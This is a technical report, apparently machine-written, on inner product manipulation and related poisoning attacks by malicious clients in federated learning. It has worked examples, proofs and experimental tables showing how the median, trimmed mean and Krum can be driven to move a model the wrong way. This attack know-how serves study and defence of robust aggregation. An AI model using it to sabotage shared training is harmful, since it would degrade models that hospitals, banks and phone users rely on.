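# Gradient Alignment Attacks and Cosine-Based Defences in Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning

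## Federated training and the condition for progress

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that never leave the devices or organisations that hold them. A keyboard app such as Google's Gboard, which uses the method, can learn to suggest the next word without uploading what people type, and hospitals can build a shared diagnostic model without pooling patient records. The bank WeBank uses it to predict credit risk. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "federated learning" and called the parties that hold the data "clients" and the central coordinator the "server".

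The server cannot see a client's data, so it cannot check whether the vector a client sends came from training. A dishonest client can therefore send any vector. Whether training still makes progress depends largely on whether the combined vector points in roughly the same direction as it would with only the honest clients.

Training runs in rounds. Write x for the vector of all the model's parameters and n for the number of clients taking part. The server sends x to the clients. Client i computes an update vᵢ from its own data and returns it. The server feeds the n updates to an aggregation rule, obtains one global update v, and replaces the model by

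x − ηv,

where η, the step size or learning rate, is a small positive number. The next round starts from the new model.

In the simplest version, which McMahan and colleagues call FedSGD, each update is a gradient, which lists the slope of the client's loss with respect to each parameter. The gradient points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, so the update rule has a minus sign. The server averages the gradients, giving more weight to clients with more data. Most work on malicious clients drops these weights, as does everything below. In their better-known variant, FedAvg, each client takes many steps on its own data before sending an update, which reduces the number of rounds phones must complete over slow uplinks. FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than FedSGD.

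FedAvg clients often send the difference between their new model and the old one. This difference is already a descent direction, so the server adds it. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) uses this convention, so its updates have the opposite sign from those in papers that send gradients. In this report, an update is a gradient that the server subtracts, unless a method sends model differences.

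Suppose m of the n clients are malicious, or Byzantine. The term comes from distributed computing, where it describes a component that may behave arbitrarily because of a crash, faulty hardware or an attack. Assumptions about Byzantine clients are usually pessimistic. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, for example, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) assume that Byzantine machines may know the whole system and the learning algorithm, and may collude.

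Plain averaging fails against a single Byzantine client. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove this for any weighted sum of the updates in which every client has a non-zero weight. With n clients, an attacker who wants the average to equal some vector U sends n·U minus the sum of everyone else's updates. Suppose nine of ten clients send (3,4) and the attacker wants the average to be the exact reverse, (−3,−4). It sends (−57,−76), which makes the sum (−30,−40) and the average (−3,−4). That update is 19 times as long as an honest one, so a server that checked lengths would notice it, but serious attacks are subtler.

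### What attackers want and what they know

An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy on all inputs. A backdoor attack leaves overall accuracy unchanged but makes the model misclassify inputs with a chosen feature, such as pictures of cars with stripes in the background. Attacks on gradient alignment are untargeted, because a model that moves in the wrong direction loses accuracy on all inputs.

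Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) point out in *Back to the Drawing Board* that a modest untargeted attack may go unnoticed for a long time. A model that would have reached 85 per cent accuracy on a handwriting task might reach 78 to 82 per cent under attack, and a provider that has never seen the model reach 85 per cent has no reason to suspect anything.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as its goal. The strongest attacker sees every honest client's update before choosing its own. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, call this full knowledge. They use it to estimate the most damage an attack could do, but concede that it rarely applies in practice because the data sit on many separate devices. An attacker with partial knowledge has only the data and models on the clients it controls, but it can train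 honestly on those clients and average the results to estimate the mean of the honest updates. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, study a more restricted attacker whose compromised devices cannot communicate with one another, as with malware that runs separately on each phone.

The least-informed attacker has no genuine data and sees only the global models that the server sends out. *MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022) studies this case by letting the attacker register fake clients. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) presents an attack that also needs neither honest clients' updates nor their data. Separately, an attacker may not know the aggregation rule, but Fang and colleagues found that attacks built against one rule often work against others, to varying degrees.

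Experiments on untargeted attacks commonly assume that between 20 and 50 per cent of clients are malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, think this is far too high for phone networks, since a quarter of Gboard's roughly one billion installations would be 250 million devices. They estimate a realistic maximum of 0.1 per cent for attackers who can only tamper with training data and 0.01 per cent for those who can rewrite updates. In their tests, making 0.01 per cent of clients malicious cut the accuracy of plain averaging on the handwriting task from 83.4 to 73.4 per cent. Existing robust rules, however, mostly lost less than one percentage point even when 1 per cent of clients were malicious.

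Cao and Gong reply that an attacker needs few resources to create fake clients, because one computer can emulate many phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues had already set that case aside, arguing that a provider that cannot keep out millions of fake accounts should fix its device checks before it deploys federated learning. That is sound advice, but it only shifts the problem to the device checks. In a federation of ten banks, one rogue member is already 10 per cent of the clients, and protection comes mostly from contracts and professional IT staff. The large shares of malicious clients in the experiments are best read as stress tests.

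### Length, inner product and cosine

Three quantities describe how an update relates to the true gradient g, which is the gradient of the overall loss on honest data at the current model. As an example, let g = (3,4).

The length of a vector g, written ‖g‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For g = (3,4) it is √(9 + 16) = 5. The inner product ⟨g,v⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. For v = (4,3) it is 3·4 + 4·3 = 24. Cosine similarity is the inner product divided by both lengths, here 24/(5·5) = 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees.

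The vector −0.2g = (−0.6,−0.8) has length 1. Its inner product with g is −1.8 − 3.2 = −5, and its cosine with g is −1, the lowest possible value. Its size would not lead a server to reject it, since it is shorter than g. The vector (−4,3) is as long as g but at a right angle to it, so its inner product with g is −12 + 12 = 0 and its cosine is also 0.

The cosine between two vectors does not depend on their lengths. The vectors 0.01g and 100g both have cosine 1 with g, although the first barely moves the model and the second may move it far past any good solution. A defence that filters updates by their cosine with a reference direction must therefore control length separately.

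### When a step lowers the loss

Let F(x) be the loss on honest data when the model's parameters are x, so that g is the gradient of F at x. Assume that F is L-smooth, which means that its gradient cannot change too abruptly: between any two points x and y it changes by at most L‖x − y‖. Then for every update v and every step size η,

F(x − ηv) ≤ F(x) − η⟨g,v⟩ + (L/2)η²‖v‖².

This is the descent lemma of optimisation theory. F(x) is the loss before the step. The term −η⟨g,v⟩ is the change in loss if the slope stayed constant along the step. The term (L/2)η²‖v‖² is the most that curvature can add to the loss.

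The proof is short. Walk in a straight line from x to x − ηv and add up the slope on the way:

F(x − ηv) − F(x) = −η ∫₀¹ ⟨∇F(x − sηv), v⟩ ds.

The gradient at each intermediate point is g plus a deviation. The g part contributes −η⟨g,v⟩. The point a fraction s of the way along the step is sη‖v‖ away from x, so by smoothness the deviation there has length at most Lsη‖v‖ and adds at most Lsη²‖v‖² to the integrand. Integrating over s from 0 to 1 gives the factor ½. *TUON* (2026), a paper on an optimiser for language models, uses the same argument to derive a version that holds for any norm.

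From the inequality, the loss must fall whenever η⟨g,v⟩ exceeds (L/2)η²‖v‖². Dividing by η gives the condition

0 < η < 2⟨g,v⟩ / (L‖v‖²).

If the inner product is positive, some range of step sizes is safe. If it is zero or negative, the range is empty. The bound is lowest at half the upper limit, η = ⟨g,v⟩/(L‖v‖²), where the loss falls by at least

cos²(g,v) · ‖g‖² / (2L).

This best guaranteed gain depends on v only through its cosine with the gradient, so the length of v does not matter. An attacker who lowers the cosine of the global update to 0.1 cuts the best guaranteed gain to 1 per cent of its full value without reversing the update's direction.

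A small example makes the numbers exact. Let the loss be a round bowl, F(x) = ½‖x‖², with the model currently at (3,4). The gradient at any point x is then x itself, so g = (3,4), L = 1, the loss is 12.5, and the inequality holds with equality. One step with η = 0.1 gives:

| Global update v | Inner product with g | Cosine | Loss after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3,4) | 25 | 1 | 10.125 |
| (4,3) | 24 | 0.96 | 10.225 |
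| (−4,3) | 0 | 0 | 12.625 |
| (−0.6,−0.8) | −5 | −1 | 13.005 |

For v = (4,3), the safe range of step sizes ends at 2·24/25 = 1.92, and a step size of exactly 1.92 leaves the loss unchanged at 12.5.

The row for (−4,3) shows why an update can do harm even when its inner product with the gradient is zero. The step is tangent to the contour of the bowl, so the loss doesn't change to first order. But the step also moves the model slightly outward, and the curvature term raises the loss by 0.125. If every global update is perpendicular to the current gradient and matches its length, each round multiplies the loss by 1.01, which takes it from 12.5 to about 33.8 after 100 rounds. The increase per round is small, of order η², but the model also loses the progress that honest updates would have made in those rounds.

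A positive inner product can also be too small for the chosen step. The server does not know g, so it cannot compute the safe range of η each round and must fix η in advance. Suppose it picks η = 1, the ideal value for honest updates on this bowl, and attackers steer the global update to a vector of length 5 whose cosine with g is 0.4. The inner product is 10, but the loss changes by −10 + 12.5 = 2.5 and rises to 15.

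Weissmann's *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) shows that a positive inner product (in the sign convention used here) is sufficient for a small enough step to lower the loss, but not necessary. At a strict local maximum of the loss, the gradient is zero, so every inner product with it is also zero, yet any small enough step lowers the loss. The inequality gives only an upper bound, so when the inner product is zero it doesn't determine whether the loss will fall.

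Honest gradients are noisy because each client computes its gradient on a random sample of its data. *Stochastic Optimization Algorithms for Problems with Controllable Biased Oracles* (2023) averages the inequality over this sampling. The inner-product term then contains only the mean of the update, and the noise affects only the squared length, which is multiplied by η². Smaller steps therefore reduce the effect of noise relative to progress, but they do not do the same for an attack that shifts the mean, because that harm scales with η just as progress does.

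A variant of the lemma puts a number on a shifted mean. Leave out the noise, write the global update as v = g + b, where b is the error, and keep η at or below 1/L. The curvature term is then at most (η/2)‖v‖², and a little algebra gives

F(x − ηv) − F(x) ≤ (η/2)(‖b‖² − ‖g‖²).

The loss must fall as long as the error is shorter than the gradient. *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (2020) proves a fuller version that includes noise. The error is measured as a distance, which most robust aggregation rules control.

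### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Blanchard and colleagues' definition of resilience includes the condition on direction, requiring that the inner product of the aggregation rule's output with g be, on average, above a positive multiple of ‖g‖². *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) requires only that this average not be negative, so a rule that makes no progress can satisfy it. Three aggregation rules are frequently used to try to meet such requirements.

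The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. For parameter k the server takes the k-th entry of all n updates and keeps their median.

The trimmed mean also works one parameter at a time. The server sorts the n values, discards the largest k and the smallest k, and averages the rest. The trim count k must be at least m, or malicious values can remain after trimming.

Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, compares whole vectors. For each update, it sums the squared distances to the n − m − 2 nearest other updates. The update with the smallest sum becomes the global update. MultiKrum instead averages several of the updates with the smallest sums.

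Suppose four honest clients send 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and an attacker sends −4. The honest mean is 0.3, but the plain average is −0.56, which has the wrong sign. The median is 0.2, and so is the trimmed mean with one value cut from each end. Krum scores each value by summing the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours, then returns the value with the lowest score. The scores are 0.05 for 0.1, 0.02 for 0.2, 0.05 for 0.3, 0.25 for 0.6 and more than 34 for −4, so Krum also returns 0.2.

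All three rules assume an honest majority. The median and the trimmed mean need 2m < n, and Krum needs 2m + 2 < n. No better rule can avoid this assumption, because if half the clients are malicious, they can pose as an honest population with different data, and the server can't tell from the updates which half is honest. The honest majority must also hold in every round. Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, had every client take part in each round because a random sample can have a malicious majority. If 30 per cent of a large population is malicious and the server samples ten clients, at least half of them are malicious about 15 per cent of the time.

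In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) measure a rule's error as the worst-case squared distance between its output and the honest mean, divided by the variance of the honest updates. Even with an honest majority, no rule can get this ratio below m/(n − 2m) when m of the n clients are malicious. With 50 clients, this lower bound is one third when 10 are malicious, 2 when 20 are, and 12 when 24 are. For Krum with 10 malicious clients out of 50, their bounds place the ratio between 1.5 and about 7.8. For MultiKrum averaging 40 updates, the upper bound is about 4.4. Because these bounds are relative to the variance of the honest updates, an attacker can cause larger errors when honest clients disagree more.

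### Honest clients that disagree

Honest clients' updates differ because their data differ. For example, one person may type in Portuguese and another may type mostly about football. Researchers call such data non-IID, short for "not independent and identically distributed". McMahan and colleagues define the non-IID setting as one in which a single client's loss may be an arbitrarily bad approximation to the overall loss.

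Honest clients' gradients can point in directions far from their mean. Suppose one honest client's gradient is (7,1) and another's is (−1,7). Their mean is (3,4), but the two gradients are at right angles to each other, and each has a cosine of only 0.71 with the mean. A server that required a cosine of at least 0.9 with the mean would reject both clients.

Robust rules can perform poorly when clients hold different data, even without an attacker. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) give a simple example in which an odd number of clients alternately hold +1 and −1. The true mean is about 0, but the median and Krum both return +1 or −1. They then trained a classifier on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with 20 honest clients and some digits much rarer than others. In a separate test on balanced data, 5 of 25 clients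 were malicious and only copied the updates of one honest client, an attack they call mimic.

| Rule | Test accuracy, similar data, no attacker | Different data, no attacker | Different data, mimic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 37.3% |
| Median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 64.3% |

Under the mimic attack, both robust rules did far worse than plain averaging. Testing updates one at a time cannot catch this attack, because every malicious message is a copy of an honest update. When all clients held similar data, every rule stayed above 90 per cent accuracy under the same attack.

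Karimireddy and colleagues propose averaging the updates in small random groups and applying the robust rule to the group averages. Groups of size s cut the variance by a factor of s, but one malicious client corrupts its group's average, so the malicious share of the inputs can also grow by up to a factor of s. Li and colleagues compared eight robust rules under five attacks and found that all were much weaker on non-IID data.

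A bound r on the distance between the global update and the gradient g no longer guarantees progress once r exceeds ‖g‖. Blanchard and colleagues use the fact that the inner product of the update with g is at least ‖g‖² − r‖g‖. With ‖g‖ = 5 and r = 4, it is at least 5, so the update meets the condition for progress. Later in training the gradient has shrunk, say to length 0.5, while sampling noise and differences between clients keep the honest updates spread out and r about the same. The inner product can then be as low as −1.75.

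Xie and colleagues give a one-parameter example. Three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with mean 0.1, and two malicious clients send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1. It excludes the −4 and is only 0.2 below the honest mean, but it has the opposite sign, so the model moves the wrong way.

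## Sending the reversed gradient: inner product manipulation

Xie and colleagues turned this gap between distance and direction into an attack, which they call inner product manipulation, or IPM. The malicious clients compute the round's honest mean h, reverse it and rescale it, and every one of them sends the same vector

−εh.

The attacker chooses only the strength ε, a positive number. The malicious updates are shorter than almost any honest one at ε = 0.1 and a hundred times as long as h at ε = 100. Results at different strengths are hard to compare, because a strength that defeats one aggregation rule can have no effect on another.

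In this form the attack needs full knowledge of the honest updates. An attacker who can't see them can still reverse the gradients its own clients compute, which Li and colleagues treat as a separate attack called sign flipping.

### Why a bound on distance does not fix the sign

Robust aggregation rules usually come with a guarantee that the global update v lies within some distance r of the true gradient g. The vectors that satisfy the guarantee fill a ball of radius r around g. If r is smaller than ‖g‖, the ball does not reach the origin, and every vector in it points at least partly along g. The widest angle belongs to the line from the origin that just touches the ball. That line, the vector g and the radius at the touching point form a right-angled triangle, so the sine of the angle is r/‖g‖ and

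cos(g,v) ≥ √(1 − r²/‖g‖²).

With r = 3 and ‖g‖ = 5, the cosine is at least 0.8. The best guaranteed gain per step is proportional to the square of the cosine, so it is at least 64 per cent of its value when the cosine is 1.

Once training reaches ‖g‖ = 2, with r still 3, the ball contains the origin and a region beyond it. The update −0.5g has length 1 and lies exactly 3 away from g, so it satisfies the guarantee, even though it moves the model in the direction that increases the loss fastest.

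The harm depends on how far the model is from the minimum when ‖g‖ drops below r. For F(x) = ½‖x‖², the gradient equals the position, so an attacker who can shift the update by 3 can push the model outward whenever it is within 3 of the minimum, but cannot stop it from moving inward when it is further away. With small steps, the loss hovers around 4.5 instead of falling to zero, which is tolerable for some tasks. In a neural network, nothing guarantees that the region where ‖g‖ < r is small enough for a model inside it to be useful.

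Xie and colleagues conclude that the definition of tolerance should be about direction, which is why they require, for honest gradients with a common expectation g, that

⟨g, E[v]⟩ ≥ 0

for every choice of malicious vectors, where E[v] is the expected global update. They add that the earlier theorems are correct and merely insufficient.

That is a fair description of the situation with Krum. Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum meets their own, stricter condition on direction if the gradient is long enough compared with the noise. Write N for the typical length of the noise in one honest gradient, that is, the square root of its expected squared distance from g. Their condition is ηN < ‖g‖, with

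η² = 2 · [ n − m + (m(n − m − 2) + m²(n − m − 1)) / (n − 2m − 2) ].

With 25 clients, 11 of them malicious, η is about 58.6, so the guarantee applies only when the gradient is almost 59 times as long as the noise. The noise shrinks only with the square root of the batch size, so a client whose noise is as long as the gradient would need about 3,400 times as much data per step to meet this condition. Krum can still point the right way when the condition fails, but the theorem no longer guarantees it, which leaves a wide range of settings in which IPM might succeed.

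Karimireddy and colleagues kept the bound on distance but made it depend on the spread of the honest clients' gradients and the fraction of clients that are malicious. They combined it with worker momentum, a running average of each client's own gradients, which reduces the spread.

### The plain average: shrinking before flipping

IPM is easiest to analyse when the server simply averages. The n − m honest updates sum to (n − m)h and the m malicious ones to −mεh. Dividing by n gives

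v = [1 − (m/n)(1 + ε)] h.

The global update is always a multiple of h. The multiple is positive as long as

ε < n/m − 1,

and negative beyond that. With 5 malicious clients out of 25 the threshold is 4. At that strength the 20 honest updates sum to 20h, the five malicious ones to −20h, and the model stands still. At ε = 0.5 the average is 0.7h, which is the right direction and a step 30 per cent shorter. Li and colleagues give the same condition, as does *Byzantine-Robust Aggregation for Securing Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024).

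The threshold for ε rises quickly as malicious clients become rarer. If they make up 1 per cent of clients, ε must exceed 99, and an update more than 99 times as long as the honest mean is easy to spot. *Aggressive or Imperceptible, or Both* (2024) lists this need for a large malicious share among IPM's major drawbacks.

A shorter step can still do harm, though. The table lists the multiple of h that the formula predicts alongside results that two groups measured with plain averaging. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier from scratch on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and report accuracy. Benjamin, Asokan and colleagues (2024), in *FedSECA*, used CIFAR-10, the satellite images of EuroSAT and the skin-lesion images of FedISIC. They report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

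| Test | Malicious clients | ε | Flip threshold | Average, as a multiple of h | No attack | Under IPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 5 of 20 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.63 | 82.4% | 81.2% |
| Li and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 5 of 20 | 100 | 3 | −24.25 | 82.4% | 10.0% |
| Benjamin and colleagues, EuroSAT | 2 of 7 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Benjamin and colleagues, FedISIC | 2 of 6 | 1.3 | 2 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
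| Benjamin and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 2 of 5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

When the attack shrinks the average to 0.63 of the honest mean, it lowers accuracy by about one percentage point. At 0.08, the average still points in the right direction in theory, but the model learns nothing. The tasks also differ in other ways. The EuroSAT and FedISIC runs started from pre-trained models, and Benjamin and colleagues think the small updates in such runs make training harder to derail. Still, an attacker can defeat plain averaging just by coming close to the flip threshold, at least while the server keeps its step size fixed.

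Some later experimenters cross it on purpose. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) rejects an earlier choice of ε = 0.1, because the plain average copes with it, and sets the strength to three times the threshold. With 30 per cent of clients malicious that means ε = 7 and an average of −1.4h. (The formula there has a stray minus sign. Read literally, it would have the malicious clients send a positive multiple of the honest mean.)

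### The median and large reversed values

The coordinate-wise median fails in a different way. Suppose the honest mean is positive in some coordinate, and m of the n = 2m + 1 clients are malicious, the largest possible minority. The malicious clients all send values below the smallest honest value. In sorted order, the m malicious values come first, so the median, at position m + 1, is the smallest honest value. If that value is negative, the median has the wrong sign.

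This is what happened to the honest values −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 in the example above. The attackers sent −4 and −2, but any two numbers below −0.1 would have produced the same median, so attackers can use large strengths against the median without weakening the attack. Small strengths can work too. If both attackers send −0.05 (ε = 0.5), the median is −0.05, which again has the wrong sign.

Xie and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let n = 2m + 1, let all honest gradients have expectation g, and let each coordinate have variance at least σ². If every coordinate of g is smaller in absolute value than

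σ/√(n − m − 1),

then malicious vectors exist for which the inner product of g with the expected median is negative. The proof rests on an inequality for the smallest of several values, which they take from a 1971 paper by D. M. Hawkins: the expected smallest honest value is at most g − σ/√(n − m − 1). Once g is below the limit, that quantity is negative.

The inequality holds for the standard deviation of the honest values sampled in a round. The theorem states it for the variance of the distribution they come from, and the spread of a sample can differ a lot from that of its distribution when the noise is skewed. Suppose that 13 honest clients each send 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, and that 12 clients are malicious. Then g = 0.05 and σ is about 0.218, so the condition holds because g is below the limit of 0.218/√12, or about 0.063. But no honest value is negative, and with an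 honest majority the median always lies between the smallest and largest honest values. No attack can make the median negative, so the theorem is false as stated.

Replacing σ with the expected spread of the sample repairs the proof and lowers the limit in this example to about 0.042, which is below g.

For ordinary noise the slip does not matter, and the theorem is far too cautious. If the noise is normally distributed, the smallest of 13 honest values lies on average 1.67σ below the mean. The median therefore has the wrong sign on average in every coordinate where the gradient is smaller than 1.67σ, whereas the theorem's limit is 0.29σ.

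The median's shift depends heavily on the size of the malicious minority. If only 5 of 25 clients are malicious, the median is the eighth smallest of the 20 honest values and shifts by only about 0.31σ.

Conversely, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) proved in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* that the median keeps a positive inner product with g when ‖g‖ exceeds √(n − m) times the noise length N. With 13 honest clients, the factor is 3.6. Neither theorem covers gradient lengths between 0.29N, where the attack theorem applies, and 3.6N, and much real training happens in this range.

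### Krum and small reversed values

An enormous reversed vector fails against Krum, which selects the update with the closest neighbours. Xie and colleagues give an example with six honest values, 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, whose mean is about 0.217, and three malicious clients that all send −0.1. With nine clients, Krum scores each value by adding up its squared distances to the four nearest others. The score is lowest for −0.1, so Krum selects it, although its sign is opposite to that of the honest mean.

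Each malicious value has two identical copies at distance zero. Its other two nearest neighbours are 0 and 0.02, so its score is 0.01 + 0.0144 = 0.0244. The lowest honest score is 0.0304, for the value 0, whose nearest neighbours are 0.02 and the three malicious values. Krum therefore returns −0.1, and the model moves the wrong way.

If the attackers send −0.5 instead, their score rises to about 0.52. Krum now returns the honest value 0.14, which has the lowest score, 0.106. Each attacker's value still has identical copies among its neighbours, but its other two neighbours are too far away for its score to be low.

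The theorem for Krum describes the worst case n = 2m + 3. It assumes that every honest gradient lies within ‖h‖ of the honest mean, that any two honest gradients are at least β apart, and that ε‖h‖ ≤ β. If the number of honest clients exceeds

2(ε + 2)²/ε² + 2,

then Krum selects the malicious vector and the global update is −εh.

Each malicious update has m − 1 identical copies, so only two honest neighbours contribute to its score. These are at most (2 + ε)‖h‖ away, so the score is at most 2(2 + ε)²‖h‖². An honest update is scored on n − m − 2 neighbours, each at least ε‖h‖ away, so its score is at least (n − m − 2)ε²‖h‖². Comparing the two bounds gives the condition.

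These conditions are much stricter than the attack needs. The theorem requires more than 20 honest clients for ε = 1, more than 52 for ε = 0.5, and more than 884 for ε = 0.1. In their experiments, Xie and colleagues broke Krum at all three values of ε with 14 honest clients. They note that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

A rough calculation shows why this is so easy. Gradients have many coordinates, so independent noise vectors are nearly at right angles to one another. Suppose each honest update is h plus a noise vector of length s, at a right angle to h and to the other clients' noise. The squared distance between two honest updates is then 2s², and the squared distance from the malicious vector to an honest update is (1 + ε)²‖h‖² + s². When s is large, the malicious vector lies near the centre of the honest updates and is closer to them than they are to each other.

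With 25 clients and 11 malicious ones, Krum counts 12 neighbours. A malicious update has ten twins and two honest neighbours, for a score of 2(1 + ε)²‖h‖² + 2s². An honest update surrounded by honest neighbours scores 24s². Krum therefore picks the malicious vector when

1 + ε < 3.3 · s/‖h‖.

If the noise is as long as the honest mean, every attack strength below 2.3 succeeds. If the noise is less than about 0.3 times as long, no attack strength does. Krum therefore becomes safer when s falls relative to ‖h‖, for example through bigger batches or worker momentum, and less safe when the gradient shrinks, as it does when training succeeds.

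### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Xie and colleagues tested both predictions on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients and a small convolutional network. Each client computed its gradient on 50 images. Training first ran without attacks so that the model could make some progress. Then, in every round, the attackers replaced a random subset of the updates with −εh. Each result is an average over ten runs.

| Rule | Malicious clients | Strengths tested | Outcome |
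|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 12 of 25 | 10, 0.1, 0, −10 | Fails at 10 and 0.1, makes no progress at 0, withstands −10 |
| Krum | 11 of 25 | 0.1, 0.5, 1, 10 | Fails at the small strengths, including 1, and withstands 10 |

A negative strength means the malicious clients send a vector in the honest direction. At a strength of −10, the median picks the most extreme honest value on the correct side, so it survives, as expected.

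Training stalls at ε = 0, even though the malicious clients send only zeros. Xie and colleagues suggest that such updates enlarge the variance of training. A more direct reason is that the median of a coordinate is exactly zero unless all 13 honest clients agree on its sign. When the 12 zeros and 13 honest values are sorted, the median is the 13th value, which is a zero if the honest values include both a negative and a positive. For a coordinate whose gradient is half as large as its noise, all 13 honest clients agree in fewer than 1 per cent of rounds, so 12 clients sending zeros can freeze most of the model.

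The same counting argument explains why ε = 0.1 works against the median, although the theorem relies on large reversed values. In most coordinates the median is the malicious value, so the global update is close to −0.1h.

Krum's results fit the rough formula above if the noise was between about 0.6 and 3.3 times as long as the honest mean when the attack began to work, which is plausible for gradients computed on 50 images.

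Researchers had tested reversed gradients before 2019. Blanchard and colleagues tested Krum against an "omniscient" attacker who sends the gradient reversed and scaled to a large length, and Krum withstood the attack. Xie and colleagues ran a similar attack in 2018 while training on handwritten digits, replacing 6 of 20 updates with the negative sum of the honest ones, multiplied by 10²⁰. Krum converged more slowly but reached the same accuracy, while the coordinate-wise median ended in a bad solution. Xie and colleagues judged the attack hard to carry out in practice and still recommended the median for most applications.

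Both tests had used long reversed vectors, the only kind that Krum reliably rejects. The attackers had assumed that a longer vector does more damage, which is true of averaging but not of a distance-based rule. Yin and colleagues' earlier experiments missed the median's weakness because their malicious clients only changed labels, turning each digit d into 9 − d. Xie and colleagues think this very likely produces values on both sides of the honest ones, whereas an effective attack puts all of its values on one side.

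### Later tests

Li and colleagues ran IPM at ε = 0.5 and ε = 100 with 5 malicious clients out of 20, so one strength is well below the flip threshold of 3 and the other far above it. The table shows test accuracies on CIFAR-10 when all clients hold similar data and send one gradient per round. Centred clipping limits how far each update can be from the previous global update. Clustering splits the clients into two groups by pairwise cosine similarity and averages the updates of the larger group. Clipped clustering does the same after shortening long updates.

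| Rule | No attack | ε = 0.5 | ε = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 82.4% | 81.2% | 10.0% |
| Krum | 67.5% | 58.2% | 50.6% |
| Median | 78.8% | 44.4% | 33.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.1% | 51.3% | 35.0% |
| Centred clipping | 82.2% | 81.2% | 8.8% |
| Clustering | 81.8% | 79.6% | 10.0% |
| Clipped clustering | 81.6% | 80.3% | 81.3% |

At the small attack strength, the plain average does much better than Krum, the median and the trimmed mean. The trimmed mean does poorly for much the same reason as the median. At a large strength, it discards the five malicious values at one end of each coordinate and the five honest values at the other end, which point most strongly in the right direction.

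Krum's 50.6 per cent at ε = 100 does not fit the theory, under which it should ignore such distant vectors. Krum trains on a single client's noisy gradient in each round, and its results in this setting vary a good deal from column to column. When clients trained for 50 steps before sending an update, Krum reached 72.0 per cent without an attack, 54.5 at ε = 0.5 and 72.3 at ε = 100, as expected.

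In that same setting, a single malicious client among 20 lowered Krum's accuracy by about 10 percentage points at ε = 0.5. Krum can select the malicious update even without identical updates from other attackers, because a short vector near the centre of widely scattered honest updates is already close enough to them.

The attack becomes much stronger when clients hold dissimilar data. On handwritten digits, with some classes missing from some clients, an attack with ε = 0.5 reduced accuracy from 80.1 to 15.6 per cent with the median and from 96.7 to 21.5 per cent with the trimmed mean. Accuracy with the plain average fell by little more than one point. Differences between clients act like the noise in the calculations above, but larger batches do not remove them.

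More recent experiments often let the attacker tune ε. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, simulated 1,000 clients, 250 of them malicious, each holding images from only two of ten classes. In every round their attacker searches a range of strengths and picks the one that pushes the aggregation rule's output furthest from the honest mean. They compared this with a "bit-flip" attack that always sends −h, which is IPM with ε fixed at 1. These are the accuracies after 800 rounds on handwritten digits, with no noise added for privacy:

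| Rule | Fixed ε = 1 | ε re-tuned each round |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 67.5% | 73.6% |
| Median | 68.9% | 68.9% |
| Centred clipping | 80.7% | 88.4% |

Re-tuning did not make the attack stronger. On the digits, it did less damage than the fixed reversal to two of the three rules, and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, the two attacks were within about three points of each other. The likely cause is the attacker's objective. Xiang and colleagues tune for distance, and a change in distance is a poor guide to direction, as Xie and colleagues had argued from the defender's side. An attacker who searched for the lowest inner product might do better. Mixing each update with the previous global update before aggregation raised the trimmed mean from 73.6 to 89.2 per cent under the re-tuned attack.

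*Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) tests a more targeted search for attack strength. Its defence recompresses each update on the server and weights each client based on the traces this leaves. The attacker runs every candidate strength through the complete defence and keeps the one that still does the most damage. On CIFAR-10, the tuned attack closely tracked the ordinary one over 50 rounds, and the malicious clients' weight stayed near zero apart from brief spikes.

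Very large strengths make the attack easier to detect, since any server can measure an update's length. *Projected Penalty-Gradient Tracking for Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (2026) uses ε = 10, twice the flip threshold of 5 for its 2 malicious and 10 honest clients. Two of the methods that degrade in this setting have guarantees only for updates below a certain length, which the attack exceeds.

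### A cosine of −1

Tuning ε changes only the length of the malicious vector, so −εh always has a cosine of exactly −1 with the honest mean, the lowest possible value. The malicious updates are also parallel to each other. Benjamin and colleagues vary ε slightly between malicious clients so that the copies are not identical, but their cosine with one another is still 1.

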